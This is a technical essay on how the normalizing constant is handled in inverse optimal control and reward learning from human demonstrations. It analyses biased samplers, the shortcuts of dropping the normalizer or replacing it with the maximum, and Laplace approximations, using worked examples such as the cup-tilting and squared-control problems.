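The software then maximises ℓ(θ) − e(θ) instead of ℓ(θ), so its gradient is wrong by −∇e(θ). Only error that varies with θ affects the estimate, because if Ẑ is the same multiple of Z for every θ, then e is constant and ∇e is zero.

A constant factor of error in Z is harmless, however large it is. One common estimate averages exp(βR) over trajectories sampled uniformly. Hoegerman and Losey note that this average differs from Z by a factor of the volume of the trajectory space, which cancels. For 700 torques that each range from −10 to 10, the volume is 20⁷⁰⁰, or about 10⁹¹¹, so the estimate can be wrong by 911 orders of magnitude and still give the right reward. If the demonstrations come from different scenes, each scene can have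 a different constant.

*Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Park and Haran, 2017) describes the same difficulty in statistical models of social networks and the spread of disease.

For weighted-sum rewards, the curvature of log Z determines how far a given error moves the estimate. Let θ* be the correct maximum and H the matrix of second derivatives of log Z there. For small errors, the learned θ is approximately

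θ* − H⁻¹ ∇e(θ*)

Since H is β² times the covariance of the features, the same gradient error shifts the weights more in directions where the features hardly vary under the model. For example, if people strongly avoid tilting a cup, the model's movements all have nearly the same small tilt, so a slight error in their average tilt causes a large change in the weight on tilt.

An estimate of Z that is right on average can still have a harmful e(θ). The logarithm of a noisy estimate is on average lower than log Z, by roughly half the estimate's relative variance. If the relative variance changes with θ, so does this gap, which biases the result.

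### A sampler with the wrong spread

In the squared-control example, one can calculate the effect of a bad sampler exactly. The model's mean square should be 1/θ. Suppose the sampler produces controls with mean square k/θ instead, where k is a constant. The software then follows the gradient −0.125 + k/(2θ), and learning stops when the sampler's mean square equals the demonstrated one:

k/θ = 0.25, so θ = k/0.25 = 4k

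With k = 1, the estimate of θ is 4, which is correct. With k = ½, where the samples lie too close to the optimum, it is 2, and with k = 2 it is 8. The earlier change of measure from u to u³ triples the model's mean square, so it corresponds to k = 3, and it gave θ = 12.

The samples imply a normalizer, although the sampler never computes one. Integrating the slope −k/(2θ) gives Ẑ(θ) proportional to θ to the power −k/2, but the correct power is −½. For k = ½, the implied ratio of the normalizers at θ = 2 and θ = 4 is 1.19 instead of 1.41. This 16% error is enough to halve the inferred dislike of effort.

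Replacing the samples with the single best movement corresponds to k = 0. The best control is u = 0 whatever θ is, so the model's average is zero and the gradient is always −0.125. Every update lowers θ until it reaches zero, where the model no longer penalises effort and Z is infinite. The person's small pushes are compared only with not pushing, so they look like evidence that the person doesn't dislike effort.

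Xu and colleagues also tried this replacement as a convenient modification of their sampling method. They justify it as sampling at zero temperature, the limit of infinite β. Learning can then settle only if some weights make the optimal movement's features equal the demonstrated averages. Such weights may exist in driving, where staying in the lane competes with smooth steering. They don't exist in the squared-control example, because the optimal movement has a mean square of 0 for every positive θ, while the demonstrations have 0.25.

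### Effects on predictions and plans

Comparing a biased sampler's output with the demonstrations can fail to reveal the bias. With k = ½ and the learned θ = 2, the sampler produces controls with a mean square of 0.25, the same as the demonstrations, so learning appears to have succeeded. But the true model at θ = 2 has a mean square of 0.5, so accurate predictions from the learned reward would have controls about 40% too large in root mean square.

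In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained image models with a sampler that started from random noise and always stopped after a fixed number of steps, between 5 and 100, long before it reached the model distribution. They treated its samples as if they came from that distribution. For models whose energy is a weighted sum of features, they showed that training makes the average features of the sampler's output match those of the data, but the model's own averages generally don't match. The sampler still produced realistic faces. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) examined image models trained with existing methods and found that running the sampler for much longer than in training made the images unrealistic in every case.

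When a sampler stops early, the direction of the error depends on where it started. Starting from widely scattered movements tends to leave the samples too spread out (k above 1), which makes the learned preferences too strong. Starting at the best movement has the opposite effect. Nijkamp and colleagues recommend keeping the short sampler and discarding the model it trained. This makes sense for generating images, but in inverse optimal control the discarded model would include the reward.

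Whether an error in θ changes a robot's behaviour depends on how the robot uses θ. Doubling or halving all the weights together doesn't change which movement has the highest reward. In the squared-control example, a robot that only optimises the learned reward will choose u = 0 whether θ is 2 or 4. The error does affect predictions of how much people deviate from the optimum, and it would affect plans if the designer later combined the learned reward with another cost on a fixed scale.

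Uneven errors change the optimal movement. Suppose a person dislikes effort equally in the shoulder and the wrist, with θ = 4 for each, but the sampler is accurate for the shoulder and has k = ½ for the wrist. The learned weights are then 4 for the shoulder and 2 for the wrist. If the robot uses them to divide a fixed total push between the two joints, it will assign two thirds of the push to the wrist instead of half.

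### Why more demonstrations don't help

The posterior divides by Z(θ) once for each of the N demonstrations, so replacing Z(θ) with Ẑ(θ) multiplies the posterior by exp(−N e(θ)), up to a constant. A 10% error in the ratio of two normalizers changes the odds between two rewards by a factor of 1.1 after one demonstration, 2.6 after ten and about 14,000 after a hundred. The effect of the evidence on the odds also grows exponentially with N, so in the long run the posterior favors the correct reward only if, on a log scale, the average evidence for it per demonstration exceeds the error per demonstration.

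With the exact normalizer and a weighted-sum reward, more data does what one would hope. The log-likelihood is concave, and Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved that in such models the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate, with a width that shrinks as 1/√N. (This assumes that the prior allows the true θ and that the data identify it.) With a biased normalizer, the posterior still narrows, but around the wrong value. The following figures use a flat prior and controls with mean square 0.25, and count each control as one demonstration:

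| Controls | Posterior mean and standard deviation, exact Z | Same, with k = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 and 2.0 | 2.8 and 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.1 and 0.6 | 2.1 and 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 and 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.1 |

After ten controls, θ = 4 is still quite plausible under the biased posterior. After a hundred, the probability that θ is 4 or higher is about 1 in 14,000 under the biased posterior, compared with about one half under the exact posterior. A robot that used the biased posterior and asked for help only when it was unsure would therefore stop asking.

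Statisticians have found the same pattern in models that are wrong for other reasons. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior then concentrates on the distributions in the model that are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that a region which should contain the true value 95% of the time may contain it at a completely different rate. A bad normalizer differs slightly because exp(βR)/Ẑ need not integrate to one, so the posterior concentrates where ℓ − e is highest. Widening the posterior to express more uncertainty would leave its centre in the wrong place.

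How accurate the normalizer must be therefore depends on the amount of data. With k = 0.95, the learned θ is 3.8 instead of 4. This error of 0.2 exceeds the posterior's standard deviation once there are more than about 760 controls, and eight movements of 100 steps each contain 800.

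## The view that the normalizer can be dropped or replaced by the best trajectory's value

The two treatments of Z(θ) that require the least computation avoid integration. One sets Z(θ) to 1 for every θ, so the likelihood of a demonstration is simply exp(βR), where R is its reward under θ. The other finds the best trajectory under each θ and replaces Z(θ) with exp(βR*(θ)), where R*(θ) is the highest reward any trajectory can earn.

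Neither dropping Z(θ) nor replacing it with the best trajectory's value, exp(βR*(θ)), usually gives a close approximation, but an error of a constant factor doesn't change which θ fits best. Dropping Z(θ) is therefore safe if it doesn't vary with θ, and using the best trajectory's value is safe if the ratio of Z(θ) to exp(βR*(θ)) doesn't vary. That ratio is roughly the volume of trajectories that do almost as well as the best one.

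### The case for the shortcuts

If the software drops the normalizer Z, it only has to evaluate the reward of the demonstrations, and it needs no planner or description of what else the person could have done. Hoegerman and Losey, who argue against this shortcut, acknowledge that estimating Z from samples requires knowing the space of possible trajectories.

The shortcut is easiest to defend when demonstrations are only a first step. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use them to form an initial belief about the reward. The robot then shows the person a few trajectories at a time and asks which one they prefer. With weights θ of length at most 1 and a prior P(θ), the initial belief is

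b(θ) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β θ·Σᵢ Φ(τᵢ))

They call this belief informative but imprecise, and rely on the preference questions for the detail. Each question has only a few possible answers, so its normalizer is a short sum. Later answers can correct a poor initial belief, unless that belief gives the truth almost no probability.

Replacing the normalizer with the maximum takes more work than dropping it, because the software must solve a planning problem for each θ, but robots already have planners. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) considers a person who pushes on two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. Pushing one arm away from an obstacle may squeeze the bag until the person adjusts the other arm, so the method scores whole sequences of pushes. The normalizer then covers every sequence the person could have made, including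 the timing of each push. The method replaces it with the score of the best sequence, which it finds by trying random timings and optimising the forces for each. This score doesn't depend on what the person actually does, so it is computed in advance for a sample of θ values and stored. During the task, the robot only has to score the pushes it measures.

The score also subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, which is the same for every θ. If most of the curvature around the best sequence comes from that penalty, the width of the peak hardly varies with θ, so the maximum score is a good substitute for the normalizer.

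Using the maximum also avoids choosing a reference measure, since the best trajectory has the same reward in any coordinates. This is convenient, but the correct answer can depend on that choice. In the squared-control example, measuring volume in u³ instead of u tripled it, and a method based on the maximum can't account for the difference.

In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) argue more generally that if a system only has to choose an action, the correct action must have the lowest cost, but how much higher the other costs are doesn't matter. They consider normalized probabilities computationally demanding and recommend avoiding them where the application doesn't need them. Both shortcuts are exact in one case they describe, ordinary regression with squared error. The equivalent here is a person who aims each control u at an unknown target g, with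 reward −(u − g)²/2. Changing g moves the peak without changing its height or width, so Z is √(2π) for every g. The best estimate of g is therefore the average control, with or without a normalizer.

In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) address a similar problem. They use the path so far to predict which object a person steering a robot arm is reaching for. Suppose the lowest-cost path from the start costs 4 to goal A and 7 to goal B. The person has now reached a point where the lowest possible total, including the path so far, is 6 for A and 7.5 for B. Without a normalizer, A looks 4.5 times as likely as B because it is nearer. Dividing by the value of the best path from the start compares the extra cost of each detour, which is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so B becomes 4.5 times as likely as A. If the cost is the sum of squared velocities, its curvature doesn't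 depend on the goal, so the peak widths cancel.

Replacing the log normalizer with β times the best trajectory's reward, R*(θ), makes the log-likelihood −β(R*(θ) − R(τ, θ)). The difference R*(θ) − R(τ, θ) is the demonstration's regret, the reward the person gave up by not following the best trajectory. Maximizing the likelihood therefore means choosing θ to minimize this regret.

### What the cited papers actually do

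Hoegerman and Losey sort earlier work into three groups: papers that ignore the normalizer, papers that estimate it by sampling, and papers that replace it with the best trajectory's value. Several of the papers don't fit the group they are in.

They list three papers as ignoring the normalizer, but only Bıyık and colleagues clearly drop an integral over trajectories. The omission comes from writing the likelihood as proportional to exp(βR), which leaves out the factor 1/Z(θ).

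The other two papers model the choice of a single action from a short list, so no trajectory integral arises. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum fold the normalizer into the posterior's overall constant, on the grounds that Markov chain sampling needs only ratios. That is valid for the integral over rewards but not for a normalizer that depends on the reward. However, their method also uses actions that the person has labelled as bad, and it gives each such label the probability 1 − exp(αQ)/Z, where Q is the action's value and α plays the role of β. Evaluating that expression requires Z, which their algorithm for choosing questions computes by summing over the available actions. Their grid world has four. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) write out the full sum over actions in the likelihood.

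In the maximum group, Li and colleagues use the plain maximum, but Levine and Koltun use an approximation that depends on the slope and curvature of the reward at the demonstration. The plain maximum has no curvature term. Dragan and Srinivasa also start from a formula with curvature terms and remove them only for quadratic costs. (Hoegerman and Losey cite the later journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013).) In the sampling group, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a Laplace approximation when it learns from physical corrections.

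*A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) and *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic* (2021), which are outside this list, also use the maximum, but less obviously. Both learn driving styles by replacing the model's average features with those of the most likely trajectory. This is the same substitution because the gradient of R*(θ) is the reward gradient at the best trajectory.

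### The cup example

Hoegerman and Losey compare the methods on a problem small enough to integrate exactly. A person shows a robot how to hold a cup by choosing one angle s, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The reward is

R(s, θ) = −5 cos θ · (s + 1) − sin θ · (π/2 − s)

The two candidate values of θ are equally likely. Under θ = 0 the reward is −5(s + 1), so the cup should be horizontal. Under θ = π/2 the reward is −(π/2 − s), so the cup should be vertical. The person holds the cup horizontally, at s = 0, and β = 1.

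The demonstration scores exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067 under θ = 0 and exp(−π/2) ≈ 0.208 under θ = π/2. The belief in θ = 0 then depends on the divisor:

| Divisor | Value at θ = 0 | Value at θ = π/2 | Belief in θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Z dropped) | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Exact Z | 0.00135 | 0.792 | 95% |
| Highest exp(R) | 0.00674 | 1 | 83% |

Without Z, the robot is almost sure that the person wants the cup vertical, although they chose the best possible angle for θ = 0 and the worst possible one for θ = π/2. The log odds in favour of θ = 0 are β(π/2 − 5 − 6s), which is negative at every angle, so whatever the person demonstrates, the robot concludes that the cup should be vertical, and a larger β only makes it more certain.

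Replacing the normalizer with the maximum correctly treats a cup held at exactly s = 0 as evidence for θ = 0, but understates how strong that evidence is. Under θ = 0 the reward falls five times as steeply away from its best angle as under θ = π/2, so the peak is only about a quarter as wide at β = 1. Someone with the steeper reward is therefore more likely to land very close to the best angle, and using the maximum ignores this difference in width.

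### Adding a constant to a feature

Much of the error from dropping Z in this example comes from the "+ 1" in the reward. Replacing s + 1 with s adds 5 to the reward of every angle under θ = 0, which doesn't change the person's preferences. The belief stays at 95% with exact Z and at 83% with the maximum. Without Z, it rises from 3% to 83%, or to 99.9% if the feature uses s − 1.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, adding a constant vector c to the features multiplies each demonstration's score by exp(βθ·c). The exact Z cancels this factor, but if the software drops Z, the factors from N demonstrations multiply the posterior by exp(Nβθ·c).

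The zero point of a feature is often a convention. An arm's height could be measured from the table or from the floor, and both measurements are positive throughout the movement, even if the person keeps the arm as low as possible. With a uniform prior over weights of length at most 1, the initial belief of Bıyık and colleagues is highest for weights that point in the direction of the summed features. It would therefore favor a positive weight on height, as if the person liked the arm to be high. Redefining the feature as minus the height would reverse this inferred preference.

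This particular fault can be repaired with little computation. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot off its planned path, and the likelihood uses the exponentiated reward of the robot's original trajectory as its divisor. Only the difference between the two trajectories' features then matters, so added constants cancel. If the original trajectory was optimal under the robot's current estimate of θ, this divisor also has the same gradient as the maximum at that estimate. It therefore stays close to the maximum for a small update, without any extra planning. Like the maximum, it does not account for the width of the peak.

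### When Z does not depend on θ

Hoegerman and Losey correctly state in their first proposition that dropping Z is harmless if Z is the same for every θ. In their second, they claim that when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length 1, Z is the same for every θ if and only if the achievable features form a sphere centred at zero. This condition is neither necessary nor sufficient.

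To see why, carry the reference measure into feature space. Let ν assign to each region of feature space the volume of trajectories whose features fall in it. Then

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ·φ) dν(φ)

If ν is unchanged by any rotation, Z(θ) is the same for every θ of length 1. Conversely, if the features are bounded and Z is the same for all such θ at every β, then ν is unchanged by any rotation, because the values of this integral over all βθ determine ν.

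Suppose a robot's hand starts at the centre of a round table, the features are how far right and how far forward it ends up, and the person wants it to go in a particular direction. If the end points cover the table uniformly, the normalizer Z is the same for every direction. The features fill a disc in this example, so they don't have to lie on a circle for Z to be constant.

The condition isn't sufficient either. Suppose the hand always ends at the edge of the table, so the features form a circle, but more trajectories end on the right than on the left. Let the density at angle a from the rightward direction be proportional to 1 + cos a. At β = 1, Z is 2.6 times as large for a person who wants the hand to go right as for one who wants it to go left.

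The proof requires the same rewards to be achievable under both values of θ, which is also true for a disc. More importantly, even when the achievable rewards match, the volume of trajectories with each reward can still differ.

The practical advice still holds after the correction. Features such as height, tilt and distance travelled are never negative, so their distribution can't be symmetric around zero unless they are always zero. Subtracting each feature's average would help, but computing the average requires knowledge of the trajectory space, and one attraction of dropping Z was not needing that knowledge.

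### Does the maximum become exact for near-optimal people?

The third proposition is that inference with the maximum converges to inference with exact Z as β goes to infinity. The proof approximates Z by a sum over the best trajectory and N random others, each representing the same volume. As β grows, the best trajectory's term dominates, and the common volume cancels.

This argument is sound for a finite set of trajectories if each θ has a single best one. In the earlier example with three ways of moving a box, the maximum gives a ratio of 2.7 at β = 1, where the exact ratio is 3.7, and 20 at β = 3, where the exact ratio is 22, so its relative error shrinks as β increases.

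In a continuous space, the peak around the best trajectory gets narrower as β grows, so that trajectory can't keep representing a fixed volume. For a smooth peak in n dimensions, let H(θ) be the Hessian of the cost at the best trajectory. For large β,

Z(θ) ≈ exp(βR*(θ)) · (2π/β)^(n/2) / √det H(θ)

The factor containing 2π/β is the same for every θ and cancels. The determinant generally varies with θ, and increasing β does not remove this dependence.

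LeCun and colleagues state a related limit, in which the likelihood loss reduces to the loss based on the maximum as β goes to infinity. This limit is correct because they divide log Z by β, which makes the width term vanish. A posterior uses log Z without dividing it by β, so the width term remains.

In the squared-control example, where using only the best movement drove θ to zero at β = 1, a larger β doesn't help. The integrand's maximum is 1 for every θ and β, so replacing Z with it is the same as dropping Z. For a fair test, the demonstrated controls should also get smaller as β rises. If the true θ is 4, their mean square is 1/(4β), and exact Z recovers θ = 4 at every β. With the maximum in place of Z, the log-likelihood per control is −θ/8 at every β, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is always zero. Under a flat prior, the posterior mean from ten controls is 0.8 with the maximum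 and 4.8 with exact Z; from a hundred controls, it is 0.08 and 4.1. Dragan and Srinivasa's simplification therefore needs more than a quadratic cost. The curvature must also be the same for every candidate, but in this example the curvature is θ itself.

The cup example also contains a counterexample, in which the error increases with β. If the person holds the cup at 15 degrees (s = π/12), the demonstration has the same regret under both rewards, so replacing the normalizer with the best trajectory's value gives a 50% belief in θ = 0 at every β. The exact belief is 80% at β = 1 and approaches 5/6, or 83%, as β grows.

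At any other fixed angle, the two beliefs converge. The log odds between two rewards contain β times the difference in regret, plus a width term that tends to a constant as β grows. If the regrets differ, the first term grows without limit, and both methods become certain of the same reward. The proposition therefore holds when the demonstration separates the candidate rewards exponentially in β. A nearly optimal person will usually provide such a demonstration if the candidates have clearly different best trajectories, as with two goals on opposite sides of a table. The demonstration won't separate candidates that share a best trajectory and differ only in how strongly they penalise departures from it.

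Continuous weights fall in between, because some candidates are always very close to the truth. Suppose the person wants each control to be near 1 but also dislikes effort, with reward −½(θu² + (u − 1)²) and a true θ of 1. The best control is now 1/(1 + θ), so it depends on θ. With unlimited demonstrations, the estimates are:

| β | Exact Z | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.69 |
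| 25 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 |

The maximum improves with β here, but the remaining bias matters if there is enough data. At β = 25, the bias exceeds the exact posterior's standard deviation after about 54 controls.

The fourth proposition is that, as β goes to infinity, the maximum is at least as accurate as an average of exp(βR) over a fixed number of uniformly sampled trajectories. In the cup example with ten samples, Hoegerman and Losey found sampling more accurate for low β and the maximum more accurate for high β. That trend is plausible, since a few random samples will probably miss a very narrow peak.

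The claim does not hold in general, though, because it fails at the same 15-degree angle. If the software uses the same samples for both rewards, then as β grows its belief in θ = 0 goes to 1 with probability 5/6 and to 0 with probability 1/6, depending on where the samples fall. The average error relative to the exact belief of 5/6 is 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the maximum, and neither answer is much use to a robot. Hoegerman and Losey prefer a Markov chain method in which the normalizers cancel, and they test it in simulations and with users.

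### Collapse to a zero reward

The estimate of θ = 0 in the squared-control example is one case of a wider problem. A reward of zero for everything gives every demonstration zero regret. LeCun and colleagues warn that both shortcuts can produce a constant cost unless the form of the model prevents it.

Inverse optimization, which infers the objective behind observed decisions, has the same difficulty. Its suboptimality loss is the regret of the observed decision, which is also the loss that results from replacing the normalizer with the best trajectory's value. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) prevents the zero solution by requiring the largest weight to have absolute value 1. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) also adds constraints to exclude an all-zero cost.

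Fixing the size of the weights rules out the zero reward but still doesn't account for how widely trajectories spread around the best one. Suppose a person's dislike of effort has weight 3 for the shoulder and 4 for the wrist. At β = 1, the mean squared efforts in the demonstrations are 1/3 and 1/4. The best movement has no effort in either joint, so the average regret is half of θ₁/3 + θ₂/4. Among non-negative weights of length 5, this is smallest at (0, 5), where it is 0.63, compared with 1 at the true weights. The fitted weights would therefore imply that the person doesn't mind shoulder effort at all.

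Another remedy requires the demonstration to have a higher reward than the alternatives by a margin. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* also studies an augmented loss, which adds each alternative's distance from the demonstration to its advantage in reward before taking the maximum. In the squared-control example, the average loss becomes 0.125θ + 1/(2θ) plus a constant. This is infinite at θ = 0, so the estimate can't collapse, and its minimum is at θ = 2. But doubling the weight on the distance moves the minimum to 4, and tripling it moves the minimum to 6, so the designer's choice of margin sets the scale of θ. With exact Z, the scale would have come from the spread of the demonstrations.

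## The view that the neighbourhood of the demonstration is enough

Levine and Koltun's 2012 method estimates the height and width of the nearest peak from the reward's slope and curvature at the demonstration, and ignores all trajectories further away. It needs no planner and, unlike the best trajectory's value, accounts for the peak's width. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says researchers moved to local approximations because solving a full continuous, high-dimensional control problem inside the learning loop is difficult.

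### Fitting a Gaussian at the demonstration

Let the vector u hold all d controls of the demonstration, let r(u) be its total reward, and set β = 1. Any other movement has controls u + δ. Write g for the gradient of the total reward at u and H for its Hessian. (This H is minus the Hessian of the cost in the linear-quadratic formula.) To second order,

r(u + δ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

If the reward curves downwards in every direction, so that −H is positive definite, the exponential of the right-hand side is an unnormalised Gaussian in δ. Completing the square gives

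gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ = ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀ H (δ + H⁻¹g) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

and integrating over δ gives

Z ≈ exp(r(u) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g) · (2π)^(d/2) / √det(−H)

This is a Laplace approximation, which replaces an integral with that of a Gaussian fitted near one point. Dividing exp(r(u)) by it cancels r(u), and the log-likelihood becomes

log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π

(Anyone implementing this from the paper should know that its final formula omits the minus sign inside the determinant. Levine and Koltun also correct the indices of a Jacobian on their project page.)

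The fitted quadratic peaks at δ = −H⁻¹g, where the reward is higher than at the demonstration by −½ gᵀH⁻¹g. The slope term ½ gᵀH⁻¹g is therefore minus the demonstration's estimated regret. It is zero if the demonstration is at a peak and negative otherwise. The curvature term ½ log det(−H) is larger for sharper peaks, because a sharp peak leaves fewer alternatives that are almost as good. Scaling up the reward increases both the regret and the curvature term, and the best scale balances the two.

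If the total reward is quadratic in the controls, the expansion is exact. In the earlier two-step example, a person who applies no control has a cost of 1, while the lowest possible cost is 0.3. At u = (0, 0) the gradient is (−2, −1) and the slope term is −0.7. Its magnitude equals the reward the person gave up, and calculating it doesn't require finding the best controls.

In the squared-control example, g = −θu and H = −θ, so the log-likelihood of one control is −θu²/2 + ½ log θ − ½ log 2π. Its average over demonstrations with mean square 0.25 is the exact log-likelihood from before, which is highest at θ = 4. Using the best trajectory's value gave θ = 0 because it left out the ½ log θ term.

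### Rewards that aren't quadratic

Textbook versions of Laplace's method expand around the peak of the integrand. Expanding around the demonstration avoids finding the peak, but adds an error when the demonstration is some way from it. If all the demonstrations come from one smooth peak with non-zero curvature, this error shrinks as β grows, because the demonstrations cluster more tightly around the peak.

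The result is different when the reward has a flat-topped peak, for example when the term for the person's dislike of effort is −θu⁴/4 instead of −θu²/2. The exact Z is then proportional to θ^(−1/4), and the best estimate of θ is one over the average of u⁴. The Gaussian approximation has a normalizer proportional to θ^(−1/2), which makes its estimate three times too large. Neither more data nor a larger β corrects this error.

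The result also depends on the coordinates, more than the exact answer does. Levine and Koltun integrate uniformly over the controls. If they had used w = u³ instead of u in the squared-control example, the reward would be −θ|w|^(2/3)/2, which curves upwards everywhere except at its cusp at zero. The approximation would then be undefined at every non-zero demonstration, although the exact integral in these coordinates still gave θ = 12.

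### The computation

The slowest step is solving for H⁻¹g, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of controls. For the arm's 700 torques, this is roughly 10⁸ arithmetic operations once H is available, compared with 10³⁵ for the grid method. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, g and H are the same weighted sums of the features' gradients and Hessians. The software computes those derivatives once, at the demonstrations, and never solves a control problem inside the learning loop.

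When the reward is a weighted sum, the approximate log-likelihood is also concave wherever −H is positive definite, because gᵀ(−H)⁻¹g is jointly convex in g and −H. Any local maximum in that region is then the highest value there. Levine and Koltun also describe a version that learns a nonlinear reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible model of an unknown function, but this version lacks that guarantee.

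For long movements, they reduce the time from cubic to linear in the number of steps. By the chain rule, H has three parts:

- the curvature of the reward in the controls themselves
- the curvature of the reward in the states, carried back to the controls through the derivatives of the dynamics
- the slope of the reward in the states, multiplied by the second derivatives of the states with respect to the controls

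Levine and Koltun drop the term containing the second derivatives of the dynamics, which can link any two time steps and has no convenient structure. This amounts to linearizing the dynamics around the demonstration. The remaining problem is linear-quadratic and can be solved with backward and forward passes along the trajectory. In their tests, dropping the term made little difference.

The term that linearization drops could matter elsewhere, depending on how the designer defines the state. Suppose the control is the angle of a one-joint arm, the state is the height of the hand, and the person wants the hand as high as possible. When the arm points straight up, a small change of angle has no first-order effect on height, so all the curvature is in the dropped term. If the state is instead the joint angle and height is a feature, linearization keeps the curvature.

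The formula also requires −H to be positive definite at every demonstration, which often fails for the initial guess of θ. A demonstration may lie in a valley of the reward, or more than one standard deviation from the centre of a Gaussian-shaped feature, where the feature curves upwards. Levine and Koltun therefore add a dummy feature with zero gradient and a Hessian of minus the identity matrix. No function has both properties everywhere, but the formula uses only the gradient and Hessian at the demonstrations. They double the feature's weight until every −H is positive definite.

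The dummy weight then has to return to zero, because otherwise the optimisation would solve a different problem. Reducing it too quickly makes the matrices nearly singular. Levine and Koltun use the augmented Lagrangian method, which repeats the optimisation with a penalty on the weight and adjusts the penalty between rounds.

### The case for ignoring distant alternatives

Levine and Koltun argue that a local method, besides being faster, may be a better model of people. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that isn't the best one. The exact normalizer includes the better route, so the learned reward must account for the driver not taking it. A local method learns from the turns and infers nothing from the choice of route. In their simulations, the local method recovered the reward from such examples, while a gridded maximum entropy method did not.

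Demonstrations that aren't optimal overall are common in behavioural research. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) discusses experiments in which a subject has to reach a series of subgoals. Behaviour may be optimal at each stage without being optimal overall, and the stages may even conflict. Its remedy is to divide the demonstration into stages and fit a separate reward to each. Levine and Koltun keep a single reward for the whole movement and require only that small changes to the controls wouldn't increase that reward much.

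They call local optimality strictly less restrictive than global optimality. That is true as a condition on the demonstrations, but they acknowledge that the method can't use global optimality when the demonstrations have it.

### Two routes

Suppose there are two separate routes across a table. The movements around each route form a Gaussian peak of the same width, with a peak reward of 0 on route A and θ on route B. The volume around each peak is the same, so at β = 1 the exact Z(θ) is proportional to 1 + exp(θ), and the probability of taking A is 1/(1 + exp(θ)).

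Suppose the person demonstrates route A ten times. Under exact Z, each demonstration is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable if θ = −1 as if θ = 1, so ten of them favour θ = −1 by a factor of about 22,000. In the Laplace approximation, the slope and curvature on route A don't depend on θ, so the likelihood is the same for every θ and any number of demonstrations of A leaves the prior unchanged.

| | Exact Z | Best trajectory's value | Laplace at the demonstration |
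|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for θ = −1 over θ = 1 from ten of A | 22,000 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Probability that B is better after ten of A (uniform prior from −3 to 3) | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 2 |
| Best estimate of θ from one of A and nine of B | 2.2 | 0 | none |

Demonstrating B doesn't help either, because θ adds the same amount to every movement near B and so doesn't change any derivative there. The best trajectory's value works better than the Laplace approximation on this problem, although it did worse on the squared-control example. It depends on the height of distant peaks but not on the width of any peak, while the Laplace approximation depends only on the shape of the peak near the demonstration.

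The loss is smaller when routes share features. If B is better because it keeps the cup more level, and tilt also varies among the movements near A, then the way the person handles the cup on A gives information about the weight on tilt, and the learned weight also applies to B. But the method cannot detect a bonus that depends only on the choice of route.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the person considered. If they chose A over B ten separate times, the Laplace approximation discards nearly all the evidence. If they didn't know about B, "no evidence" is the right answer, and the 22,000 to 1 from exact Z is an error. If they compared the routes once and then drove A out of habit, they made only one choice, and the evidence from it is 2.7 to 1. The recorded movements are the same in all three cases, so the analyst also needs to know something about the person.

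### Limits, contacts and corners

The approximation also fails when the reward or the set of possible movements changes abruptly near the demonstration. Suppose a motor can only produce controls u between −1 and 1, the reward is θu − u²/2, and the demonstrated controls average 0.9. With the exact integral over the allowed range, the best estimate of θ is about 10.8, because someone with a weaker preference for pushing right would often push less hard. The Laplace estimate is only 0.9, because the Gaussian extends past the motor's limit and the fit therefore takes 0.9 to be the person's preferred push, even though it is close to the hardest push the motor allows.

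Other researchers infer the limits themselves. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes this as "constrained inverse optimal control", in which the reward is known and the constraints are not. (Its abbreviation, CIOC, is also the usual one for Levine and Koltun's method.)

Contact causes a different difficulty. A box on a table doesn't move until the push exceeds friction. If someone pushes too gently to move it, a slightly harder push wouldn't move it either, so the derivatives of the box's position with respect to the push are zero. The Laplace likelihood then doesn't depend on how much the person values moving the box. The exact normalizer includes the harder pushes that would have moved it, so under the exact likelihood a gentle push is evidence that the person cares little about moving the box.

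The approximation is even worse for costs with corners. Suppose the effort term in the reward is −θ|u|. With the exact Z, the estimate of θ is one over the average size of the controls. The approximate Z is infinite for every θ, because the reward is linear on either side of zero and so H = 0 at every non-zero control.

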